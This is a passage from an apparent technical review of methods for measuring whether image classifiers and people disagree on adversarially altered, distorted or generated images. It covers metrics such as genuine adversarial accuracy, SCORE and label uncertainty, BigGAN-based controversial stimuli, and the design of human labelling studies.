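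Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the images to which people had given a new label. On the algorithm's images at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with people's new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at this limit, agreed 8% of the time. At 0.3, the undefended network agreed on 33% of the images, and a network adversarially trained for that limit agreed on none. The percentages at 0.3 rest on about 21 images, but the direction was the same in every comparison. When the researchers trained networks against larger and larger changes, the networks became more robust in the usual sense but agreed less with people on these images.

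The most striking case is a certified defence, a model with a mathematical proof that it gives the original label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 pictures generated by the algorithm, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original label, which people no longer saw in many of the pictures.

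Such a model can still do well on ordinary test images because the dataset contains shortcuts that people don't use. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel barely affects that count. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts less useful by also rotating and shifting the training images. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

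The MNIST percentages don't carry over to photographs, because a change of 0.4 is 102/255, nearly thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Photographs have the same underlying problem, though. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and they show the result next to the original photograph with random noise added. The two changes are the same size by the straight-line measure, but the noise is invisible. A model that is stable for all changes of that size must call the pineapple a goldfinch. They also cite work in which noise of 25/255, about three times the benchmark's limit, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. The 727 invalid images suggest that 8/255 is already too much for some photographs. How often a robust CIFAR-10 model keeps its answer when people would change theirs is a separate quantity. Measuring it requires images altered to change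 people's answers.

### Genuine adversarial accuracy

One response is to remove the altered images whose label is in doubt. Kim and Malde (2020), in *Proper Measure for Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to do this without asking people. They begin with an example on a number line, where class −1 runs from −2 to −1 and class 1 from 1 to 2. A sensible classifier switches between the classes at 0. A strange one also switches at 0, but assigns everything below −4 to class 1. The two have the same ordinary robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. If the change must be an exact size, however, the strange one can score higher. For example, a point at 1.5 that moves left by 6 lands on −4.5, which only the strange classifier puts in class 1.

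Nobody looking at the number line would want credit for that answer, since −4.5 lies much closer to the points of class −1. Genuine adversarial accuracy therefore lets each altered point count only for the data point nearest to it. For changes of size $\epsilon$,

$$a_{\text{gen}}(\epsilon) = \mathbb E_{x \in S(\epsilon)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big[f(x^*) = c_x\big]\Big]$$

$c_x$ is the label of $x$, and $x^*$ is the most damaging of the points that lie exactly $\epsilon$ from $x$ and are closer to $x$ than to any other data point. The average runs over $S(\epsilon)$, the set of data points that have at least one such neighbour. Since no altered point counts twice, the same picture never needs two different labels, and a model can be perfect on clean and altered images at once.

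Computing the score requires only the labels and the distances between images, so it takes far less work than a human study. The score also uses pixel distance to define the right answer. Kim and Malde prove that the classifier with the best possible score on a given dataset is the one that copies the label of the nearest image. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, this classifier is right 35.08% of the time when distance is measured in a straight line and 16.79% when it is measured by the largest change in any pixel. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. On MNIST, the classifier is right 97.29% and 73.67% of the time. The nearest image is therefore a reasonable guide to what people see in a digit but a poor guide to what they see in a photograph.

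The restriction also does not address the invalid images on CIFAR-10. According to Kim and Malde, training photographs of different classes are so far apart in pixel values that the regions within 8/255 of them never overlap. If an attack changed a photograph of a horse so that people saw a dog, its nearest neighbour would still be the original photograph, and the model would still be scored as correct only if it answered "horse".

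### Robust error against the changed label

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, let the right answer change along with the image, and they let it change by degrees. Write $p_d(y|x)$ for the true label distribution of an image $x$, $p_\theta(y|x)$ for the model's probabilities, and $B(x)$ for the set of images an attacker may turn $x$ into. The usual robust error, the quantity that adversarial training reduces, compares the model's output on the altered image $x'$ with the label distribution of the original:

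$$R_{\text{Madry}} = \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln(P_k/Q_k)$, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Pang and colleagues replace one symbol, so that the comparison is with the label distribution of the altered image. They call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

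$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the true distribution for a photograph is 0.95 horse and 0.05 dog, and an attack shifts it to 0.40 horse and 0.60 dog. On the altered picture, a model that still outputs 0.95 horse has an error of 0 under the usual definition and 1.14 under SCORE, while one that outputs 0.40 horse has an error of 0.70 under the usual definition and 0 under SCORE. The usual definition penalises the second model for matching the true distribution of the altered picture. Pang and colleagues regard this as a paradox and as one source of the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

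SCORE comes close to defining graded disagreement under attack, but nobody can compute it directly. It requires the label distribution of every picture the attacker might try, and a dataset supplies labels only for its own images. A gradient-based search also requires the slope of that distribution, which shows how pixel changes would shift it. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate these slopes with generative models but found the estimates too noisy to use.

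They settled for bounds. If a true distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|R^{D}_{\text{Madry}} - C\big| \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{Madry}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p_d(y|x),\,p_d(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The constant $C$ is the average of the largest shift an attacker can cause in the true label distribution. If $C$ is zero, the usual error and SCORE are equal. Otherwise, reducing the usual error below $C$ makes SCORE rise again. In a simulation where Pang and colleagues knew the true distribution, $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise once training had reduced the usual error to about that value. They say $C$ can't be computed precisely for real images.

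The practical result was a training loss that used squared error instead of KL divergence. This change raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 48.39% to 49.41%. The evaluation stayed the same because Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label never changes inside $B(x)$, even though the probabilities may. Under that assumption, a right-or-wrong version of SCORE equals ordinary robust error. Bartoldson and colleagues later found deceptive images that violate the assumption.

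An evaluator can still estimate the error at individual attacked images by having enough people label each one and comparing the proportions of their answers with the model's probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the maximum in the formula, since a worse image may exist elsewhere in $B(x)$. Having people label every image produced during the search would require far more judgements. A ten-step attack on 10,000 images produces 100,000 intermediate images, and collecting fifty answers for each would mean five million judgements for one model.

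### Label uncertainty and the limit on robustness

People's uncertainty about the original photographs is much easier to collect, and it already says something about how robust a model can be. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use CIFAR-10H, a set of soft labels that people provided for the CIFAR-10 test images. If $\eta(x)_k$ is the share of people who choose class $k$ and $c$ is the reference label, the label uncertainty of an image is

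$$\mathrm{LU}(x) = 1 - \eta(x)_c + \max_{k \neq c}\, \eta(x)_k$$

It is 0 when everyone gives the reference label. It is 0.2 when 90% do and 10% choose one other class, 1 when another class is as popular as the reference label, and 2 when everyone agrees on a different label. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2%, or 200 images, score above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also say that some 400 images score above 1.2, which can't be true if only 200 exceed 0.7.)

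Robust models tend to fail where people disagree. The images that RobustBench's models got wrong had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over the whole test set was below 0.1. Zhang and Evans use this to estimate intrinsic robustness, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier of a given type could reach. They start from the fact that every classifier makes some ordinary mistakes, which occupy an error region among the possible images. An attacker succeeds on any image within $\epsilon$ of that region. The most robust classifier is therefore the one whose errors sit where the fewest other images are nearby:

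$$\text{limit} = 1 - \min_{E}\ \mu(E_\epsilon) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(E) \ge \alpha,\ \ \mathrm{LU}(E) \ge \gamma$$

In this formula, $E$ is the error region, $E_\epsilon$ is $E$ plus everything within $\epsilon$ of it, and $\mu$ is the share of images a region contains. The constant $\alpha$ is the smallest clean error rate considered. Earlier estimates did not constrain label uncertainty, so the errors could occur anywhere, even on images whose labels everyone finds obvious. Zhang and Evans require an average label uncertainty of at least $\gamma = 0.17$, to match real models' mistakes.

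For classifiers with at least 8% clean error and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy is about 82%, against 90% without the condition. The best model at the time reached 66%. The search for the best error region is greedy and builds the region from boxes, so the 82% isn't a proven ceiling. A better search could find a region with fewer neighbours, which would raise the estimate. The estimate also applies only to classifiers whose mistakes resemble those of current models.

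Zhang and Evans also tested letting a model decline to answer on the most uncertain images. Removing the 2% of images with uncertainty above 0.7 raised one model's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. The model had failed on most of the removed images, since its accuracy would have risen to 60.7% if it had failed on all of them.

Computing any of this requires soft labels from people, which most datasets lack. Zhang and Evans tried confident learning, which uses a model's own probabilities to find images with doubtful labels, but it picked out different images from the ones people disagreed about. Their soft labels also describe only unattacked photographs. The horse that became a dog may have had an uncertainty near 0 before the attack and well above 1 afterwards. Measuring that change would require new answers from people who see the attacked picture.

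## Choosing images that can expose disagreement

People can label only a tiny share of the pictures an evaluator might show them, so the evaluator needs pictures on which people and models could plausibly differ. If a photograph shows an obvious cat and every model answers "cat", fifty human answers will not separate one model from another. The four main sources of useful pictures are attacks within a norm limit, distortions of increasing strength, unrestricted attacks, and controversial stimuli, which are images optimised so that two models confidently give them different labels.

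### Inside and outside the training limit

Adversarial training directly constrains a model only within small boxes around the training photographs. The four sources differ in how far outside these boxes their images lie.

| Images | Where they lie | Does adversarial training constrain the model there? | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded attacks | Inside the boxes around test photographs | Yes, as far as training carries over to new photographs | Remaining instability, and labels that the attack has changed for people |
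| Graded distortions | On a path from a clear photograph to an unrecognisable one | Only where the distortion is very weak | The strength at which models start to fail and people don't |
| Unrestricted attacks | At any distance from a photograph | Mostly not | Errors on large changes that leave the object recognisable |
| Controversial stimuli | Wherever the search can reach | No | Category boundaries that differ between models |

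Norm-bounded attacks are the natural test of whether adversarial training worked, but they are poorly suited to comparing category boundaries. Ordinary models fail on nearly all of these attacks, so the results can't rank them. Robust models are trained to keep their labels under such attacks and usually do, and some of their failures occur on invalid adversarial images.

### Distortions of graded strength

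Blur, noise and frost degrade an image without targeting a particular model. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) compared people with three well-known networks under twelve such degradations. People were more robust to nearly all of them, and their errors and the networks' errors became less alike as the signal weakened.

Later benchmarks usually apply each distortion at a few fixed settings. ImageNet-C, the standard one, uses five. A fixed setting does not have a fixed effect on people, however. The same increase in brightness can wash out a pale photograph and make a dark one easier to read. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measure strength by the visible damage. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original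 picture's information a person could still extract from the altered one, and define the visual change as

$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \max\big(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x')\big)$$

The visual change $\Delta_v$ is 0 for an image that has lost nothing and 1 for one that has lost everything. To test a model, researchers draw random photographs, distort each by a random amount, compute $\Delta_v$, and calculate the share of correct answers at each level of visual change. They then fit a smooth falling curve $s(v)$ to these shares. The area under the curve is the model's visually continuous corruption robustness, its average accuracy over the whole range of visual change. A second version replaces accuracy with consistency, the share of images that the model labels the same before and after distortion.

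People get a curve of their own, $s^h$, to set against the model's curve $s^m$. Two scores compare them:

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\, s^h - s^m)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s^h\,dv}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\, s^m - s^h)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s^m\,dv}$$

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) equals 1 if the model does at least as well as people at every level of image damage. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is above 0 if the model beats people at any level. Suppose people get 90% right on the less damaged half of the range and 50% on the more damaged half, while a model gets 80% and 60%. Both average 70%, but the HMRI is 0.93 and the MRSI is 0.07, which shows that people do better at some levels and the model does better at others.

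To measure the human curves, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose one of 16 categories. The experiment covered 14 kinds of distortion and produced about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

Covering the whole range of visual change altered some rankings. Shen and colleagues divided the scale into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. For the nine distortions shared with ImageNet-C, their set covered 59% to 100% of the scale, compared with 33% to 59% for ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images with a visual change below 0.5, and two related networks swapped ranks under that distortion when the researchers added the missing range.

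No model matched people's accuracy over the full range of Gaussian noise. The closest were a large self-supervised transformer (DINOv2-giant), a smaller transformer (DeiT-B) and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L. These three overtook people only when the visual change exceeded 0.85, where little of the picture is left. The largest remaining gaps were for blur. People's accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable for four kinds of noise, but on heavily damaged pictures the models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. Testing only one type of noise would not have exposed this disagreement.

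The same three models reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency, but the comparison favors them. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so human consistency had to be measured by comparing different people's answers, and it falls whenever two people disagree about a picture. Each model is compared with itself, so it is perfectly consistent when the image is undamaged.

A high HMRI for accuracy doesn't imply agreement on individual pictures either. A model and a group of people could both get 70% of the pictures right at some level of blur but fail on different ones. The method varies the strength of the distortion but scores each answer only as right or wrong. Training can also raise the score directly. After Shen and colleagues retrained an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 12,000 distorted pictures, its HMRI for glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77, which may show only that the network had learned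 glass blur.

### Large changes that people have checked

An unrestricted attack may change a picture by any amount, as long as the result looks acceptable to people. It might recolour a wall or redraw the whole scene with an image generator. Without a norm limit, nothing guarantees that people will overlook the change, and attackers have often claimed on weak evidence that people do.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a procedure for testing the claim. After checks for colour blindness and comprehension, each participant rates 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants don't necessarily see both versions of the same photograph. Six further items are included to detect participants who aren't paying attention.

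Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible only if there is evidence that the mean ratings of real and attacked pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other. They run one test against the possibility that real pictures rate more than 0.2 points higher and another against the possibility that they rate more than 0.2 points lower, and the attack must pass both. The usual test for a difference would not be enough, because failing to find one might just mean that the study was too small.

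They applied this to three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, the technology behind modern image generators. All six targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which makes it harder to succeed with a small change. None of the six was imperceptible to the 346 participants. For the colour attacks, the ratings were nowhere near the margin:

| Attack | Mean rating of real pictures | Mean rating of attacked pictures | Difference |
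|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

Attacked photographs need a baseline because even real ones received an average rating of only about 1, or "probably real". A study of one attack costs about £215. OpenAI's GPT-4o could do a first screening for less, but it consistently detected the changes for only four of the six attacks.

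Asking people whether an image has been altered doesn't measure whether they disagree with a model about its category. A participant can be certain both that someone has tinted a lizard purple and that it is still a lizard. If the model answers "handbag", the image has exposed a disagreement, however obvious the tint.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to name the category of photographs covered with a coloured grid of hexagons, seven to a row. They used three opacities on a scale from 0 to 255. At an opacity of 128, the grid is about half transparent and easy to see, and it can shift a pixel value by up to 128 steps, 32 times the usual ImageNet limit. Six people, with no time limit, chose among ten classes for 25 pictures at each opacity level, while the models classified the full dataset those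 pictures came from.

| Accuracy (%) | No grid | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (mean of six) | 100.00 | 97.33 | 96.00 | 93.33 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on a different grid | 99.85 | 99.13 | 97.43 | 87.16 |
| DINOv2-B | 99.97 | 99.26 | 95.82 | 86.52 |
| ViT-B | 99.72 | 98.24 | 90.04 | 59.49 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.90 | 89.32 | 52.05 | 26.17 |

People stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity, so the pictures still showed what their labels said, and the ordinary ResNet-50's collapse is a real disagreement with people. All three of the stronger models in the table beat people at an opacity of 64, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 also did so at 96. These results contradict Zimmerli and colleagues' conclusion that people were more robust than the models at all opacities. The human figures are also coarse. Six people and 25 pictures make 150 answers, so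 the gap between 96.00% and 97.43% is about two answers. People lead every model by a clear margin only at 128.

The best models misclassified about 13% of the full dataset, most of which no participant saw. Zimmerli and colleagues describe this figure as the models' error rate on images that people identified correctly at that opacity, but people might have found some of the unseen images difficult too. To count disagreements, an evaluator has to show people and models the same images and compare their answers on each one.

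### Why controversial stimuli need a generator

Blur and hexagons expose disagreement only by chance, but controversial stimuli guarantee it because two models label them differently. If one model calls a picture a lion and another calls it a race car, either answer from a person counts for one model and against the other. A third label, if allowed, counts against both.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used this idea in 2020 on handwritten digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs, adjusting the pixels directly by gradient descent. According to Reznik and colleagues, people tended to agree with the robust model when the other model was not robust. When both models were robust, the pictures were often unrecognisable.

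A likely reason is that faint noise is enough to change an ordinary model's answer, so the picture can still look like the class the robust model assigns. With two robust models, the search has to make large changes, and most of the pictures it can reach by changing pixels freely show no object.

An unrecognisable picture that a model confidently calls a lion exposes a mismatch with people, but it doesn't test where the model separates lions from race cars. Classifiers learn to tell classes apart, not to reject unrecognisable pictures. People forced to choose between "lion" and "race car" for such a picture would be guessing.

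Reznik and colleagues therefore restricted the search with a generative prior, a model of what natural images look like. They used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and searched over its inputs instead of over pixels. For any input, BigGAN produces an image with the shapes and textures of a photograph. Some of the resulting images look unnatural or are hard to describe, but all contain object-like forms, and participants largely agreed on which of two labels fitted them.

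The restriction limits the search to pictures that BigGAN can generate. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, as the classifiers were, so the search cannot find disagreements about pictures unlike anything in that dataset.

### Making the 1,008 images

Reznik and colleagues started with four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255: two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each image, they picked two of the classifiers and gave each a different target class from a list of four animals and four vehicles. For example, ResNet-101's target might be "lion" and Swin-L's "race car".

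BigGAN takes two inputs: a list of 128 random numbers that determines details such as pose and background, and a list of 1,000 weights that sets how much of each ImageNet class to draw. The search varies the 128 numbers and the weights for lion and race car, with the other 998 weights fixed at zero, so it can specify any blend of the two classes. The researchers also capped the Euclidean norm of the 128 numbers at 11.5, just above its typical value in BigGAN's training (about 11.3), so that the generator would not receive inputs far from those it was trained on.

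For a candidate input $u$, BigGAN draws the picture $x(u)$, and both classifiers process it. With $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ as the two classifiers' probabilities and $A$ and $B$ as their target classes, the search minimises

$$\mathcal L(u) = -\ln f_\theta\big(A \mid x(u)\big) - \ln f_\phi\big(B \mid x(u)\big)$$

The loss approaches zero only if both probabilities approach 1. If ResNet-101 gives "lion" 0.90 and Swin-L gives "race car" 0.90, the loss is 0.21. If they give 0.99 and 0.10, it is 2.31, because very high confidence from one model can't make up for low confidence from the other. The probabilities cover all 1,000 classes, so a target class must outscore every other class to get a high probability.

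The search uses CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a method that needs no gradients. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 130 numbers. In each round, it draws 22 candidates from the distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards those with the lowest loss. A run ends when it stops making progress or after 500 rounds, so it tries at most 11,000 candidate pictures. The final image comes from the centre of the distribution. Because CMA-ES needs only the classifiers' outputs, gradient masking can't affect the search. The method would also work on a commercial model that returns probabilities but whose parameters are secret.

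Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight classes form 56 ordered pairs, since "lion for ResNet-101, race car for Swin-L" is a different assignment from the reverse. Reznik and colleagues ran the search eight times for each combination, or 2,688 times in all. An image was eligible if each classifier gave its own target class a higher probability than the other's. They then ranked the eligible images by the smaller of the two target probabilities:

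$$C(x) = \min\big\{f_\theta(A \mid x),\ f_\phi(B \mid x)\big\}$$

An image with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 therefore ranks above one with 0.99 and 0.60. They kept the three highest-ranked images for each combination. The first 2,688 runs supplied 991 images, and extra runs for the difficult combinations brought the total to $6 \times 56 \times 3 = 1{,}008$.

The eligibility rule is less strict than the loss. An image could qualify with "lion" at 0.04, "race car" at 0.02 and nearly all the remaining probability on some third class. The ranking favours images on which both models are confident, but a combination that needed extra runs to find three eligible images had few to choose from. For the most controversial image of each combination, the mean probability of the target class was 0.99, though this was calculated over only the two target classes, not all 1,000.

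### Targeted and non-targeted models

Each of the four classifiers is a targeted model for the 504 images made using a pair that included it. It is non-targeted for the other 504, because the search for those images did not use it. The two sets of images are useful for answering different questions.

If an evaluator selects images because a model fails on them, those images can't show how often the model fails. Suppose one model disagrees with people on 2% of ordinary photographs and another on 20%. Given enough time, a search that keeps only disagreements can collect 500 images for either model, and each model then has 0% agreement with people on its own set. The size of each set reflects how much computation the search used.

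Controversial stimuli avoid the most obvious form of this problem, because the search doesn't use human answers and so can't select images by which model people will side with. But participants choose between the two target classes, so every answer agrees with exactly one of the two models. If the models are targeted equally often, their average agreement has to be about 50%, whatever people answer. The average of all four targeted models therefore doesn't measure how human-like they are as a group.

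The design leaves open how the 50% divides among the models. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with enough randomness added to match the real participants' disagreements. That classifier agreed with the simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of trials on its own targeted images, while its opponents agreed less often. A model with human-like boundaries would therefore have stood out in the real experiment, but none did.

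Testing a model only on images made for other models has the opposite weakness. A fault peculiar to one model shows up when the search probes that model but may never appear in images made to divide two others. All four classifiers agreed with people less often on their targeted images than on their non-targeted ones, so an evaluation without targeted images would have missed part of the disagreement.

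This also affects anyone who reuses the published images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional robust models from RobustBench, which were non-targeted for all 1,008 images. They started from the 24 highest-ranked models and excluded ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller versions of both, and three models built on their trained parameters, because close relatives might share the faults that the search had exploited. The 17 still include other models with the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L designs, trained separately. A new model's score on these images is comparable with the 17 models' scores, or with the original four models' scores on their non-targeted images. Comparing it with a targeted score would make the new model look more human-like than it is. To test the new model as severely as the original four, an evaluator has to pair it with each of them, run the search again and show people the new images.

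Each non-targeted image exists only because two other robust models disagreed about it, so these images don't give an average rate of disagreement either. Estimating that rate requires a random sample from a stated population, such as Shen and colleagues' sample of photographs and distortion strengths. An evaluator who wants to know both the average rate and a model's worst faults needs both kinds of image, scored separately.

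## Collecting human judgements and estimating their reliability

Evaluators can get graded human answers by pooling many people's single choices or by asking each person for a confidence rating.

### Pooled choices and confidence ratings

The soft labels that Zhang and Evans used come from CIFAR-10H, the largest collection of pooled choices for CIFAR-10. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) showed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to Mechanical Turk workers, who clicked one of ten labels arranged around each image. Each of 2,571 people labelled 200 images, 20 from each class, for $1.50. After removing 14 people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 511,400 choices, an average of 51 per image (range 47 to 63).

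CIFAR-10 was chosen partly because its pictures are only 32 pixels square. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects, so a few answers per picture would provide little information. The dataset also includes many pictures close to a category boundary.

Reznik and colleagues asked participants to choose between two labels for each controversial stimulus and to rate their confidence. Each label had three buttons: "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing". Sixty people each judged 168 of the 1,008 images, so every image had exactly ten raters. The participants didn't know that the labels were conflicting answers from two models. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used a similar scale, from "somewhat confident" to "very confident", for choices between two sentences.

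Confidence ratings carry information, even though words like "certain" mean different things to different people. Reznik and colleagues predicted each person's choice from the majority of the image's other nine raters. The predictions were correct on 85.0% to 86.8% of all trials, depending on the targeted model, and on 92.6% to 93.5% of the trials that people marked "certain".

People are poor at putting numbers on their own uncertainty, so in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) did not ask for percentages. They asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9 on each image of a handwritten or synthetic digit. This takes ten answers per image, but it shows which alternatives a person considered.

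### A 60/40 split and a person who is 60% sure

Suppose 60 out of 100 people call a picture a cat and 40 call it a dog. A label distribution like this could mean that people are certain but divided, or that they are all unsure. Asking each person twice, or collecting confidence ratings, would distinguish the two cases. If people were certain, they would all repeat their first answer. If they were unsure, and each had an independent 60% chance of saying "cat" each time, only 52% would repeat their answer ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). In practice the figure would be higher, because some people remember what they said.

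A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 matches the label distribution of either group. Individual members of the unsure group would assign a similar probability, but nobody in the divided group would. Label proportions alone therefore can't show whether a model is uncertain where a person would be.

Pavlovic and colleagues show a real image of a digit on which raters disagreed although none chose "unsure", and others on which most raters were unsure (four of six on one, six of ten on another). On some other digits, all the raters chose the same label, but some of them marked it "unsure".

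A small convolutional network trained on the original MNIST labels had an average KL divergence from the distribution of human answers of 0.18 on new digits that all raters labelled alike, and 2.21 on digits where the raters varied. Training the same network on human soft labels left the divergence on the first group almost unchanged and cut it to 0.67 on the second. The network's graded disagreement with people was therefore concentrated on images that people found difficult.

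The researchers also checked whether a network's confidence fell as more raters expressed doubt. They tested a network with two hidden layers on synthetic digits, each made by blending two real ones. The rank correlation between confidence and the share of unsure raters was −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 after training on the majority label alone, and −0.10 after training on labels generated by another model. The soft labels already gave "unsure" answers less weight, which accounts for part of the −0.72. All this evidence comes from small networks and unattacked digits, so it doesn't show how well a robust ImageNet model's confidence tracks human doubt.

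### Answer options, viewing time and practice

The form of the question affects how much people seem to disagree. In the MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, all raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Pavlovic and colleagues found complete agreement on only 60% of their MNIST digits. Their sample may have contained more difficult digits, but the question format probably explains part of the difference, since a person who had to pick one digit would say "7" but might also mark "1" if allowed to choose several.

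Viewing time matters because a brief display limits people to a first impression. Shen and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, while Peterson and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues set no limit. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that when a picture appeared for only about 70 milliseconds, people were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if an attack had pushed the picture towards "dog". According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, human accuracy fell by less than 10%. To find out whether an attack has removed an object from a picture, an evaluator should give people unlimited time, because an object they can find by looking carefully is still there. A time limit is better for studying what people see at a glance.

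People also improve with practice. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), participants matched labels to pictures that looked like television static, and they agreed with the machine more often on later trials. Showing each person the images in a different random order keeps the practice effect from favouring particular images. Randomising the positions of the labels keeps people's tendency to click on one side from favouring particular labels.

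### The dispute over fooling images

The static pictures belonged to a larger study, which started a dispute about how to measure agreement. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can make sense of fooling images, which look meaningless to people but are confidently labelled as familiar objects by a network. Their main set contained 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. They told participants that a machine had labelled the pictures and asked them to guess the labels.

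When people chose between the machine's label and a random label from the other 47 images, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them picked it more often than chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance, as did 90% of a separate group who answered the question "What is this?". Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and machines classify adversarial images in robustly related ways.

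Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected that the 88% is a share of people, not a share of answers. Guessing among 48 labels gives one match in 48 trials on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. A person with two matches counted as much as a person with 48. By this method, Dujmović and colleagues calculate, about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the machine:

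$$P(\text{2 or more matches}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{1 match}) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45$$

The average participant matched the machine on 10.1% of the images, or fewer than five out of 48. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the images. The average is nearly five times the chance rate, so the agreement is real but weak.

Agreement also varied widely between images, which the average does not show. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and people usually chose that label. But on about three quarters of the images, people's most common answer was not the machine's label. Dujmović and colleagues put 21 of the 48 images at or below chance, whereas Zhou and Firestone counted 79% as above chance, presumably because they included images that were only very slightly above it.

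The choice of labels has at least as large an effect. The values in the last column of the table include a standard correction for guessing. If people know the answer on a share $g$ of trials and guess evenly on the rest, their agreement is $a = g + (1-g)c$, where $c$ is the chance rate. Solving for $g$ gives $g = (a-c)/(1-c)$.

| Labels offered | Chance | Mean agreement | Corrected for guessing |
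|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and one random label | 50% | 74.2% | 48% |
| Machine's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% | 23% |
| All 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8% |
| Machine's label and three random labels (ten of the images) | 25% | 49.8% | 33% |
| Machine's label and three similar-looking objects (same ten images) | 25% | 28.5% | 5% |

The corrected figure falls from 48% to 8% across the first three rows, which use the same images. It would stay the same if people either recognised the object or guessed blindly, but they can also rule out labels without recognising anything. For example, the machine labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano". Someone who sees only an orange curve can reject most random labels, but not "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp", which Dujmović and colleagues offered as alternatives. They tested these similar-looking labels and the random ones on separate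 groups of 100 people.

The 28.5% also depends on how the alternatives were chosen. Dujmović and colleagues picked the similar-looking labels by eye to suit the pictures, which lowers agreement, just as random labels raise it. In another experiment, they used 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, and based the alternatives on labels that other people had suggested for the same pictures. Agreement fell below the 25% expected by chance, which isn't surprising when the alternatives are the answers people naturally give.

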